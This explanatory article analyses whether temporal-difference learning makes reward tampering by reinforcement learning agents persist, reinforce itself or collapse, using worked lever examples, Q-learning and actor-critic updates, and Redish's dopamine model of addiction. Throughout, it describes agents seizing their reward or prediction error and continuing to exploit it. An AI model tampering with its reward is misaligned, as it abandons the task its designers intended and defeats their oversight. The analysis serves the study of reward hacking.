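# Does temporal-difference learning make sustained reward tampering unstable or self-reinforcing?

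## Reward, value, prediction error and tampering

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. The designer chooses the reward so that an agent that collects a lot of it will have done the intended task. Reward tampering occurs when the agent gains improper influence over the process that produces the reward. An older name for it, wireheading, goes back to experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. The rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain (Hibbard, 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*).

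Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a widely used family of reinforcement learning methods that learn from prediction error, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it got. Prediction error is different from reward and value, and the three respond differently to tampering. Confusing them can make it seem that an agent that held its own reward at the maximum would grow dissatisfied once it came to predict the maximum, and would then either look for something stronger or lose interest. This argument seems plausible partly because dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles prediction error, respond less to a reward that the animal fully predicts, and because people tend to get used to good fortune.

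### Reward, return and value

At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy is the rule by which it acts: for every state, a probability for each action. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the agent never stops. A reward of r on every step adds up to r/(1 − γ), which for r = 1 is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An agent that holds its reward at a fixed level receives this stream.

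The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The agent does not know the true value, so it keeps an estimate and improves it with experience. If the estimates were right, the value of a state would equal, on average, the reward on the way out of it plus the discounted value of the next state. The mismatch on any one step is the prediction error, or TD error:

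δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way (the step size) towards the new evidence:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the agent currently has V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 6, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and it moves from s to s′ with a reward of 1. The new estimate of the value of s is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so δ = 1.4 and V(s) rises to 5.14. If the same transition repeats while V(s′) stays at 6, δ is 1.26, then about 1.13. Each repetition shrinks δ by a tenth, and V(s) approaches 6.4, where δ is zero. The reward is 1 every time, and δ shrinks only because the agent's prediction improves. If the reward then dropped to 0, δ would be 0 + 5.4 − 6.4 = −1, and V(s) would start to fall.

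For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, these estimates provably converge to the true values if the step size shrinks in a suitable way. The term −V(s) is much of the reason, since a rising estimate reduces the error that pushes it up. The other estimate in the formula, V(s′), is a weaker point because the agent is learning one estimate from another, so a mistake about one state can spread to its neighbours.

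### What agents do with the prediction error

State values alone do not tell an agent how to act. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods, therefore estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries a random one. SARSA waits until the agent has picked its next action a′ and computes

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

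so its estimates describe what the agent really does, random slips included. Q-learning puts in the best action on offer, whether or not the agent goes on to take it:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The difference shows up in a well-known gridworld with a cliff. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent's random moves occasionally send it over. SARSA learns a longer path farther from the edge. Both methods use δ only to correct entries in the table, and the agent chooses actions by comparing those entries.

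In actor-critic methods, the critic learns V by the rule above, and the actor holds the policy. The actor uses δ to adjust the action the agent has just taken, making it more likely in that state if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. The prediction error therefore changes behaviour directly, which will matter for tampering. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, δ averages zero over the policy's actions in a state. For a single action, it averages that action's advantage, meaning how much better the action does than the policy's average in that state. The actor still shifts towards better-than-average actions, but the shift shrinks as it settles on one of them and the policy's average rises to match. Weakening a habit takes a negative δ, so a fully predicted reward, which gives a δ of zero, does not weaken it.

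None of these agents has δ as its goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that manipulating the reward can be optimal regardless of δ. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an action available in every state manipulates the measurement and always yields 1. Honest task actions yield at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1. Manipulating forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can get. Taking one task action and then behaving optimally is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The gap is at least 1 − r_task, which is positive at every discount factor. Since the derivation doesn't involve δ, the result still holds after the agent has learned to expect the manipulated reward. It could fail if the manipulated reward wears off or manipulation is sometimes unavailable, because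 either would break the proof's assumptions.

An opposing objection is that theorems about optimal agents reveal little about what training produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not care about reward at all. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot forms habits about rubbish, and when it later works out what the button does, nothing in its history gives it a reason to press the button. The convergence theorems do guarantee reward-maximising behaviour, but only for agents that explore thoroughly, and a real machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

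Turner had in mind methods that adjust the policy directly, as the actor does. The argument seems to give a strong reason to doubt that agents will start tampering, but it is weaker once an agent has done so. An AI might press the button by accident early in training and so become more likely to press it again. Turner's first reply to this worry is to keep the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effects. That reply doesn't address whether tampering would last after the first press.

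### What counts as tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. They define tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming a badly specified reward function. The standard example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). As Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) summarize it in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, an agent meant to race a boat circled one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward, and never headed for the finish line. The score counter worked correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*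 (2018) says that a better reward function can in principle fix gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward function, however good it is.

Usage varies between authors, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing results. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. Because this definition is based on outcome, it covers both the boat and any agent that rewires its own score.

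The learning rule does not make these distinctions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. Two floor tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects everything. The tiles belong to the "reward function" only because the designer regards them that way, and Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody could identify the tampering from a description of the states, actions and rewards alone. A TD learner treats a switch tile like any other state that leads to a high r. Any prediction about reward tampering based on TD learning should therefore also apply to a loophole that yields reward just as reliably.

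An agent can tamper with its reward at several points between the world and the learning rule. It can corrupt the inputs to its reward function. In one of the gridworlds that Opryshko and colleagues use, the agent's job is to water tomatoes, and a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The agent can also change the reward function, as with the switch tiles, or overwrite the reward it produces. Majha and colleagues ran an existing gridworld simulation in which a blue tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, around 10¹⁶. They added variants in which the tile alters the reward function or the observations instead. Their agents plan by simulating possible futures. Agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently took the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity.

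All of these seize the reward, and they affect learning in the same way. A high r enters an ordinary update, and V can grow to match it. Something could also seize a TD agent's prediction error, δ. The Alignment Forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word "wireheading" for direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, and gives as examples setting the reward register and taking dopamine agonists (drugs that mimic dopamine). In TD terms, these two examples probably affect different quantities. The register holds r. If dopamine carries the prediction error, as the leading hypothesis in neuroscience has it, the drug acts after the agent has subtracted its expectation, so learning cannot cancel the drug's effect. With δ stuck at 1.4 in the earlier example, V(s) rises from 5 to 5.14, 5.28, 5.42 and so on, continuing past 6.4.

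### Persistence, self-reinforcement, escalation and instability

Most research on tampering does not study what agents do after they discover an exploit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that in most earlier work, exploiting the reward channel is already the best or dominant choice under the reward the agent optimises, so the only question left is whether agents find the exploit. Their behaviour afterwards raises at least four questions, which can have different answers.

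Tampering is persistent if the agent continues once it has begun. A Q-learning or SARSA agent would do so as long as its estimate for tampering stayed higher than its estimates for the alternatives. Tampering is self-reinforcing if each act makes the next more likely. In an actor-critic agent, this would happen while δ was positive. The agent might then continue tampering at a steady rate, so tampering can persist after self-reinforcement has ended.

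Escalation means seeking a larger reward, a higher dose or more control as time goes on. An agent whose reward is already at its ceiling has no larger reward to seek, but it could still have reasons to protect its access, which is a question for the causal analysis of incentives. Instability could mean that small departures from tampering grow until the agent abandons it, or that the learning process itself diverges. Divergence might not be visible in the agent's behaviour, because the agent could press the same button forever while its value estimates grew without limit.

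The word "dissatisfied", which made the opening puzzle seem convincing, does not refer to any of the four, and nobody can test whether an agent is dissatisfied until the word is defined. AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk, describes a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. In this picture, wireheading pushes the counter up directly, so a successful tamperer is very satisfied for as long as the counter stays high.

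In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining an agent's happiness as its TD error rather than its reward, setting aside whether the agent has any conscious experience. They argue that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the structure of the learning problem unchanged, so it should not make measured happiness jump. With γ = 0.9, for example, an extra 1 per step raises every value by 10 but changes none of the agent's choices. They also prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero under any policy. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) makes a related proposal, that emotions are manifestations of TD processing.

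An agent that has held its reward at 1 for a long time, with γ = 0.9, has a value estimate of 10 and a prediction error of 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. By the counter, it is as satisfied as it can be. By Daswani and Leike's definition, it is neither happy nor unhappy, like an honest agent that has completely learned its task. Whether it presses the button again depends on how the value of pressing compares with the value of doing something else, which neither measure shows.

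## A seized reward: the prediction error fades but the preference stays

The argument that an agent will get bored with a seized reward runs as follows:

1. A reward that the agent seizes and holds steady becomes predictable.
2. Once the agent predicts the reward, its prediction error is zero.
3. An agent with no prediction error has no motive to carry on.
4. So the agent either stops tampering or looks for a larger reward that will beat its expectations again.

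The claims about prediction are correct for an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, but the argument wrongly treats prediction error as the agent's motive.

In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz makes probably the best case for that view, though his subject is animals looking for natural rewards, not reward tampering. Monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite their dopamine neurons, which normally fire when a reward is better than predicted. Schultz infers that the error signal itself attracts the animals. A better reward than expected triggers the signal and raises the prediction, so the same reward then triggers a weaker signal. To get as strong a signal again, the animal has to find a better reward. The cycle stops only when nothing better is available. Schultz suggests that this cycle steers animals to the best rewards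 and may also make people restless and greedy.

### One state and one lever

The argument is easiest to check in a world with a single state. The agent can work honestly for a reward of 1 per step, or press a lever that sets its reward for that step to 10. Both actions return it to the same state. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose the agent has worked honestly for so long that V has settled at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From then on, it presses the lever at every step.

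Since the next state is the same state, V(s′) equals V(s), and the prediction error simplifies to

δ = r + γV − V = r − (1 − γ)V.

On the first press, δ = 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9. The update adds αδ to V, so the error on the next press is

r − (1 − γ)(V + αδ) = [1 − α(1 − γ)] δ.

With these numbers the factor in brackets is 0.99. Each press removes 1% of the error, so the error halves about every 69 presses. V stops rising when δ reaches zero, at V = r/(1 − γ) = 100. In the earlier example, where V(s′) stayed at 6, each repetition removed a tenth of the error. Learning is ten times slower here because the target depends on V itself and rises by 0.9 whenever V rises by 1.

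The table shows an agent that presses on every step. The last column is the prediction error, 1 + 0.9V − V, that it would register if it worked honestly for one step at that point.

| Presses so far | V | δ if it presses | δ if it works for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 69 | 55 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 138 | 77.5 | 2.25 | −6.75 |
| 230 | 91.1 | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| 459 | 99.1 | 0.1 | −8.9 |
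| limit | 100 | 0 | −9 |

The two error columns always differ by 9 because the two rewards do. At the start, the whole difference appears as a positive error when the agent presses, and by the end it appears as a negative error when the agent doesn't press. The boredom argument is based only on the third column.

How long the positive error lasts depends heavily on the step size. Chi's lecture notes, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), analyze the same one-state world with a constant reward of 1 and a step size of 1/t on update number t. This common schedule satisfies the conditions of the classic convergence theorem for Q-learning (the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares do not). But the number of steps needed to halve the remaining gap in the value estimate grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). Applied to the lever, with t counting presses, this schedule takes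 about 530 presses to bring V to 55 and about 540,000 to bring it to 77.5, so δ is still above 2 after half a million presses. At γ = 0.99, the first halving alone would take close to 10³⁰ presses.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove that this slowness is inherent in the 1/t schedule and that a step size shrinking somewhat more slowly avoids it. With a 1/t schedule, someone could therefore wait indefinitely for the learner's prediction errors to fade.

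The calculation also quantifies Schultz's cycle. To keep the error at its original 9, the agent would have to raise the seized reward by 0.09 on every press, forever. A constant reward of 10 limits V, which can settle only at 100. The update rule itself contains no cap, consistent with Schultz's description of reinforcement learning as able to raise predictions without preset bounds.

### Why the agent keeps pressing

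A Q-learning agent chooses by comparing its estimates of each action's value. Once these have settled, pressing the lever is worth 100, and working for one step before returning to it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. Neither action produces any prediction error, since each turns out as the agent estimated, but the agent still presses because 100 is more than 91.

An actor-critic agent would register an error of −9 on leaving, because the critic compares the honest step with the value of the state, which is 100. Q-learning compares the honest step with the agent's estimate for that same action, which is already 91, so it registers no error. The difference of 9 is instead a gap between two entries in the agent's table, and both agents behave the same way.

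A single honest step lowers the discounted return by 9 at any discount factor, because it replaces one reward of 10 with a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, ten honest steps in a row lower the return by about 59, and giving up the lever for good lowers it by 90.

The boredom argument fails even for an actor-critic agent, which has no action values to compare. A prediction error of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and by this point the policy is to press.

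In practice, the error doesn't quite reach zero if the agent still occasionally works honestly instead of pressing the lever. If it works honestly on one step in a hundred, its average reward is 9.91 and V settles at 99.1. Each press then produces an error of +0.09 and each honest step an error of −8.91. These errors average to zero over all steps, but both push the actor towards the lever.

Daswani and Leike prove a general version of this. If an agent measures its prediction errors against the optimal values, its expected error is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse, whatever policy it follows. So an agent that knows its world and has learned the lever's value can't expect a positive error from doing something else.

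An action the agent has not tried can still produce a prediction error, and this case distinguishes the two accounts of motive. Suppose we add a second lever that gives a reward of 5, with an initial estimate of 0. The first time a Q-learning agent tries it, the error is 5 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 95, more than ten times the largest error in the table above. If prediction error were the motive, the agent should switch, but it keeps preferring the old lever because its estimate for the new one climbs towards 95 and stays below 100. An actor-critic agent's error is negative even on the first try, at 5 + 90 − 100 = −5.

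Schultz considers a similar problem, that small rewards an animal can't predict might draw it away from larger ones that it can. Schultz answers that this might happen for a while, but the predictions the animal learns for the small rewards are unlikely to exceed those for the large ones, so it ends up choosing the large ones.

That seems right, but it undermines the boredom argument, because it means the agent's choice depends on the reward it predicts. Schultz also notes that a fully predicted reward leaves the prediction unchanged, and that a good piece of chocolate is always welcome even when it is no better than expected. In TD terms, the agent has stopped learning about the chocolate but still values it as much as before.

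The agent still prefers a certain reward of 10 to a random one with a lower average, even if the random one keeps producing positive prediction errors. Suppose another lever pays either 0 or 18 with equal probability. Measured against a state value of 100, its errors are −10 and +8. They average −1 because the lever pays 9 on average, so the agent stays with the certain 10.

Fading prediction errors may even protect a preference. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay about agents that plan with a learned model of the world, calls this effect "Finders Keepers". Once a concept predicts a reward well, the errors disappear and the agent stops revising what it wants. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the same person learns that certain neural signals predict it too, but doesn't come to desire the signals, because no error is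 left to drive the change. The essay uses this effect to explain why an agent that understands its reward signal might never come to want it. By the same reasoning, an agent that has started tampering should keep wanting to tamper, because tampering already predicts the reward and no error is left to teach the agent to want something else.

The boredom argument is partly right about escalation. If a third lever pays 20, an agent that learns about it will switch. But it would have preferred 20 to 10 on its first press, long before the 10 became predictable. It may also be slow to discover that the third lever pays more. With an initial estimate of 0 and α = 0.1, a Q-learning agent needs 23 accidental tries of that lever before its estimate passes 100. Whether a TD agent escalates depends on what larger rewards exist and how thoroughly it explores.

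### Leaving the lever compared with withdrawal

An error of −9 on leaving looks a little like withdrawal, and dopamine neurons do something comparable. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* recounts that when monkeys had learned that a cue predicts a reward, their dopamine neurons fired below the baseline rate if the reward didn't come. Schultz cites an experiment that found the same effect with artificial excitation in place of a natural reward. Researchers excited the neurons until the animals came to expect it, and when they left the excitation out, activity dipped when it was due.

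The likeness is closest when the agent loses the lever involuntarily. If the lever disappears, the reward returns to 1 while V is still 100. The error is −9 at first, then shrinks by 1% per step as V falls back towards 10. It halves every 69 steps, as the positive errors did when V was rising. For a long time outcomes are worse than the agent expected, but the errors eventually fade. If the agent instead leaves voluntarily for a single step and comes back, V hardly moves, and the next departure produces another error of about −9.

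Relapse also has a rough counterpart. If a locked door keeps the agent away from a working lever, its estimate of the lever's value doesn't change, so it will start pressing again when it gets the chance. An agent that has settled back to V = 10 and then finds the door open registers an error of 1 + 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 81. This error occurs when the agent gains access, and pressing the lever produces no further error. That fits Schultz's account of learning, in which the dopamine response moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it.

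The comparison fails in other ways. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that neurons have a narrower range for negative errors than for positive ones, because they can't fire at a negative rate. The brain's responses to losing a reward of 100 and losing one of 10 may therefore be more alike than the formula implies. More important, honest work in the model is worth exactly what it was before the agent found the lever, whereas drug withdrawal can make a person ill. In TD terms, that illness would be a lower reward, which is different from a negative prediction error.

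Persistence doesn't depend on the negative error either. Once the Q-learning agent's estimates have settled, it can leave the lever and come back without any prediction error, and it still prefers the lever just as strongly.

### When tampering feeds itself

Pressing is self-reinforcing while values are still rising. In an actor-critic agent, the first press produces a prediction error of 9, which makes the next press more likely. Later presses have the same effect, but by smaller and smaller amounts. After several hundred presses, tampering persists but barely reinforces itself. It is also stable, because the agent's learning corrects small departures from it. An honest step produces an error of about −9, which makes honest steps rarer.

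The change is more abrupt in a Q-learning agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. Early presses raise the estimate for the lever without affecting how often the agent chooses it. Once that estimate passes the one for honest work, the agent goes from almost never pressing the lever to almost always pressing it. Further presses raise the estimate much higher but can't make the agent press more often.

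If the agent instead chooses each action with a probability that grows with its estimated advantage, the transition is smoother, but the preference for tampering can overshoot. For a while, the lever's estimate nears 100 while the estimate for work, which the agent seldom updates, is still near 10, so the gap could approach 90. Occasional steps of work then teach the agent that it can always return to the lever, which raises the estimate for work to 91 and shrinks the gap to 9, where it stays. The preference for tampering might therefore weaken somewhat with long experience, because the estimate for work rises and not because the agent gets bored with the lever.

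### Getting to the first press

None of this happens until the agent has tried the lever, perhaps several times. Suppose its estimate for honest work is 10 and its estimate for the lever starts at 0. The first press moves the lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, to 1.9. Honest work still has a much higher estimate, so the agent goes back to it. The lever's estimate passes 10 only after eight presses. If the agent acts at random on 5% of steps, choosing between two actions, it will press the lever by accident about once in 40 steps and will take about 320 steps to prefer it. With a step size of 1/t, the first press moves the estimate all the way to 19, so one accidental press is enough to make the agent prefer the lever.

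In a larger world, the agent may never reach the lever. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis with accompanying browser simulations, Aslanides (2016) ran Q-learning with 5% random moves in a 10 × 10 maze with one reward dispenser in a far corner. After 200 steps the agent's average reward was still negative, since it rarely found the dispenser. The test was somewhat unfair to Q-learning, which couldn't see the whole maze and so confused cells that looked alike. The dispenser was the intended source of reward, but a tampering device in the same corner would have been just as hard to find.

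An agent that plans ahead can seek out reward tampering without first discovering it by accident. In Aslanides's original version of the blue-tile simulation that Majha and colleagues extended, the agent looked for a dispenser as usual until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile. According to Hibbard, Ring and Orseau showed theoretically in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents will choose a "delusion box", a device that raises their observed reward. A purely trial-and-error learner, by contrast, decides whether to press the lever for the first time using estimates formed before it had any experience of the lever.

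An example from Daswani and Leike shows that those starting estimates matter a good deal. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to enter a second state where it can collect 2 on every step from then on. With γ = 0.5, moving is the better choice. If the agent's initial estimate for moving is even slightly below zero, and it never acts at random, it will never move. If the estimate is slightly above zero, it moves, receives the −1, and then discovers the steady reward. Tampering that takes some effort to set up has this structure, so a slightly pessimistic agent might never start.

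An agent with very optimistic starting estimates can look bored. Suppose its estimates for a hundred untried actions all start at 1,000. A lever worth 100 will fall short of that, and so will everything else, so the agent will keep leaving the lever to try other actions until their estimates have come down far enough. This switching comes from the starting estimates and wears off as the agent gathers experience.

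The agent's preference for the lever can form or fade only while it is still learning. If training ends before the lever's estimate has passed the estimate for work, the agent will go back to work however many times it happens to press the lever and collect 10. If training ends afterwards, it will keep pressing even when the lever no longer does anything. An agent that is still learning keeps its preference only while the lever keeps producing reward. Suppose the estimates are 100 for the lever and 91 for work when the lever stops working. Ten unrewarded presses bring the lever's estimate below the one for work. The estimate for work is then also much too high, because it includes reward expected from later presses. The agent therefore switches back and forth while both estimates fall, work towards 10 and the dead lever towards 9.

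### When the agent can choose any number

The values can converge when the seized reward is fixed at 10. But an agent that can set r to any number has no optimal policy, because it could always choose a larger number. Africa and Ting's proof doesn't apply to this case because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Whether the agent's return is finite depends on how quickly it can raise the reward. Suppose each press permanently adds 1. If the current reward is n, pressing forever at γ = 0.9 returns n + 0.9(n + 1) + 0.81(n + 2) + …, which equals 10n + 90. The reward grows without limit, but the return is finite and an optimal policy exists, which is to press on every step. If each press instead doubles the reward, each term in the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times the previous one, so the return is infinite. It is also infinite for an agent that wastes the first thousand steps before it starts doubling,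 so the usual goal of maximizing discounted return doesn't rank either agent above the other.

Even with the lever that adds 1, tabular learning does not converge if the agent treats its situation as a single state and presses on every step. The target for V keeps rising, so the error settles at 100 instead of zero and V grows by 10 per press without end. This escalation, with its permanently positive error, requires a reward that keeps growing.

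If the agent instead has a separate row in its table for each setting of the reward, it reaches every new setting with no experience of it. Convergence theorems require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, but here it never returns to a lower setting once it has left, so this condition fails. Even though the setting has no ceiling, the agent may not raise it steadily and could leave it unchanged most of the time. Suppose all its estimates start at zero. The first time it leaves the setting alone, it receives a positive reward, so leaving the setting alone now looks better than the untried alternative. It then stays there until a random move raises the setting by one.

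Real computers limit how large a reward can be. The limit was about 10¹⁶ in Aslanides's simulation, where the agent received that reward on every step after reaching the tile. The agent no longer preferred useful actions, because every action now gave the same reward. An agent has to keep choosing the lever, but after a single visit to the tile it receives the seized reward whatever it does, with no prediction errors and no gap between its action values.

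Ordinary floating-point arithmetic also includes a value for infinity. If an agent could write that into its reward, V would become infinite after one update. The next prediction error would be infinity minus infinity, which the computer stores as "not a number". From then on, the agent could not learn about that state or use its estimates there to compare actions.

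## A seized prediction error: values that keep rising

With a seized reward, V rises until the prediction error disappears. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish modelled a case in which the error never disappears and V keeps rising. The model combines the hypotheses that dopamine carries the prediction error in a normal brain and that cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the animal expected. Redish did not think this was the only effect of addictive drugs, or the only reason they are addictive.

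### An error with a floor

When the next state delivers a drug, Redish replaces the ordinary prediction error with

δ = max(γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

where d is the time the agent spends in its current state before moving on. The formula discounts R as well as V(next), because both arrive after that delay. D is the dopamine surge from the drug, and max takes the larger of the two quantities. While the drug is better than the agent expected, δ is the ordinary error plus D. Once V(now) has caught up, the ordinary error is zero or negative, and δ equals D. Since δ never falls below D, each experience of the drug raises its estimated value by at least αD, as Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues point out in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (2009).

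Suppose pressing a lever delivers a drug one step later and the episode then ends, so V(next) is 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and take R = 1 and D = 0.025 from one of Redish's simulations. On the first press, δ is 0.9 + 0.025 − 0 = 0.925, and V rises to 0.0925. The error shrinks as usual for 35 presses, until V is just over 0.9. After that, δ stays at 0.025, and every press adds 0.0025 to V.

The table compares this drug with a natural reward of the same size (D = 0) and with a drug that has the same D but no floor.

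| Presses | V, natural reward | V, drug without the floor | V, drug with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| 35 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 1.064 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 2.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 3.314 |

A natural reward twice as large would be worth 1.8, and the drug overtakes it after 395 presses.

The third column shows that extra dopamine alone doesn't make values rise forever. Without the floor set by the max, the error is 0.9 − V + 0.025, which reaches zero at V = 0.925, so D acts like a small addition to the reward. The drug acts after the agent has subtracted its expectation, but learning can still cancel D by raising V above the real reward until the ordinary error is −D. Even with a D of 10, V would settle at 10.9 without the floor. The floor makes V rise indefinitely, even when D is only 0.0001, and the size of D affects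 how fast it rises.

The floor also applies if the drug stops being rewarding. Suppose that after 1,000 presses R falls to 0 while D stays the same. V would fall without the floor, but with it δ is still 0.025 and V keeps rising. The floor is therefore a much stronger assumption than the claim that drugs release dopamine.

Dopamine neurons have only a narrow range for negative errors, which is some reason to expect a partial floor. If a negative error can't go below some limit, learning can cancel a drug surge smaller than that limit but not a larger one. The size of D then does matter, and a weak drug could behave like a natural reward while a strong one could make values keep rising.

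### Tampering that pays nothing

A seized prediction error can make an agent give up reward. In the earlier one-state world, the agent can work for a reward of 1 per step. Suppose it also has a lever that gives no reward but applies Redish's floor, which keeps δ from falling below 0.025. The agent uses Q-learning, its estimate for work has settled at 10, and its estimate for the lever starts at 0. Accidental presses raise the lever's estimate to 9 through ordinary updates, because the agent can always go back to work afterwards. The floor then adds 0.0025 per press. After 456 presses in total, the lever's estimate passes 10 and the agent switches to it. After another 40,000 presses, the estimate is about 110, although the agent has received no reward since it switched.

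With a seized reward of 10, the gap in value between pressing the lever and working settled at 9. When the prediction error is seized instead, the gap grows without limit. Working is worth 1 + 0.9Q, where Q is the estimated value of pressing, so the gap is 0.1Q − 1 and widens as Q rises. Tampering is therefore self-reinforcing for as long as it lasts. The value estimates diverge, but the agent's behaviour becomes steadier. The agent doesn't escalate to a higher dose, because the model contains only one.

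An agent that planned ahead to maximise its observed reward would have no reason to press this lever, but a trial-and-error learner learns to press it because the false prediction error corrupts the value estimates it uses to choose actions.

The result depends on the agent receiving the error only when it presses. If δ were fixed at 0.025 after every action, an action's estimate would rise by 0.0025 each time the agent took that action. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate would then keep repeating whatever it was already doing, which might be honest work.

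### Choices, costs and Redish's doubt

Redish simulated an agent choosing between a path to the drug and a path to an ordinary reward, whose size varied from 0 to 3. The agent was more likely to take a path if it ended in a more valuable state. Redish recorded its choices during actions 250–500 and 750–1,000. In both periods, a larger competing reward made the agent less likely to choose the drug, but with more experience it chose the drug more often against the same competing reward. So although the drug's value rises without limit, a large enough alternative can still draw the agent away from it at any moment, but the size needed keeps growing.

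Another simulation attached a cost to each choice and counted the choices the agent made in a session of fixed length. Plotted against cost, the number of choices as a fraction of the number at zero cost fell with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. By those slopes, a cost of 0.5 removes about three quarters of the choices of a natural reward but only two fifths of the drug choices. Drug choices fall less because the cost is fixed while the drug's value grows. In the lever example, 0.5 is more than half of the natural reward's value of 0.9 but only 15% of the drug's value after 1,000 presses. Redish inferred that vouchers for staying off a drug should work best early in the transition from casual use to addiction.

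Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the values really rise without bound. The brain probably compensates in ways that limit cocaine's effect. To represent this, Redish multiplied every R and every D by 0.99^n, where n is the number of times the agent has received the drug. The simulations gave similar results, but all values stayed finite.

In the lever example, this factor would make the drug's value level off at about 0.92. It would also weaken natural rewards to about a tenth of their original strength after 230 doses. The agent would still come to prefer the drug, but for a different reason. The floor keeps the drug's value from falling, while the value of everything else sinks as the agent relearns it. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) later described the same two possibilities: the drug's value goes to infinity or, if the brain normalises its values, all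 the others go to zero.

Dezfouli and colleagues object that it is unclear what purpose such a factor would serve in decision-making. Their own model subtracts a baseline from δ after taking the max. The baseline is the average recent reward plus a term that rises slightly with each use of the drug and falls with natural rewards. The smallest possible error is then D minus the baseline, which can reach zero or become negative. In their simulation, the drug's value stopped rising and eventually fell. The slower-moving baseline cancels the drug signal that V could not, so whether a seized prediction error produces runaway values depends on everything that can adjust to it, not only V.

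### Blocking

Experimenters can test a prediction of Redish's equation without measuring anyone's values directly. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food. When the light later appears alone, the rat responds to it only weakly, an effect psychologists call blocking. The tone already predicted the food, so there was no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the light. If the reward is cocaine and δ can't fall below D, an error remains, and the rat should learn about the light as well.

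An artificial error can overcome blocking. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues trained rats to expect sugar after a sound, then added a light. They used a laser to activate the rats' dopamine neurons while the rats consumed the sugar. When the light was later presented alone, these rats went to where the sugar used to arrive. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not, so the timing mattered.

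This is good evidence that a forced error drives learning, but it doesn't show that the error has a floor. The stimulation was new when the light appeared, so an extra D without a floor would also have produced a positive error until the rats learned to expect it. Cocaine is a better test because the rats receive the drug from the start. If the extra D had no floor, the tone would already predict it by the time the light appears, so the tone should block learning about the light.

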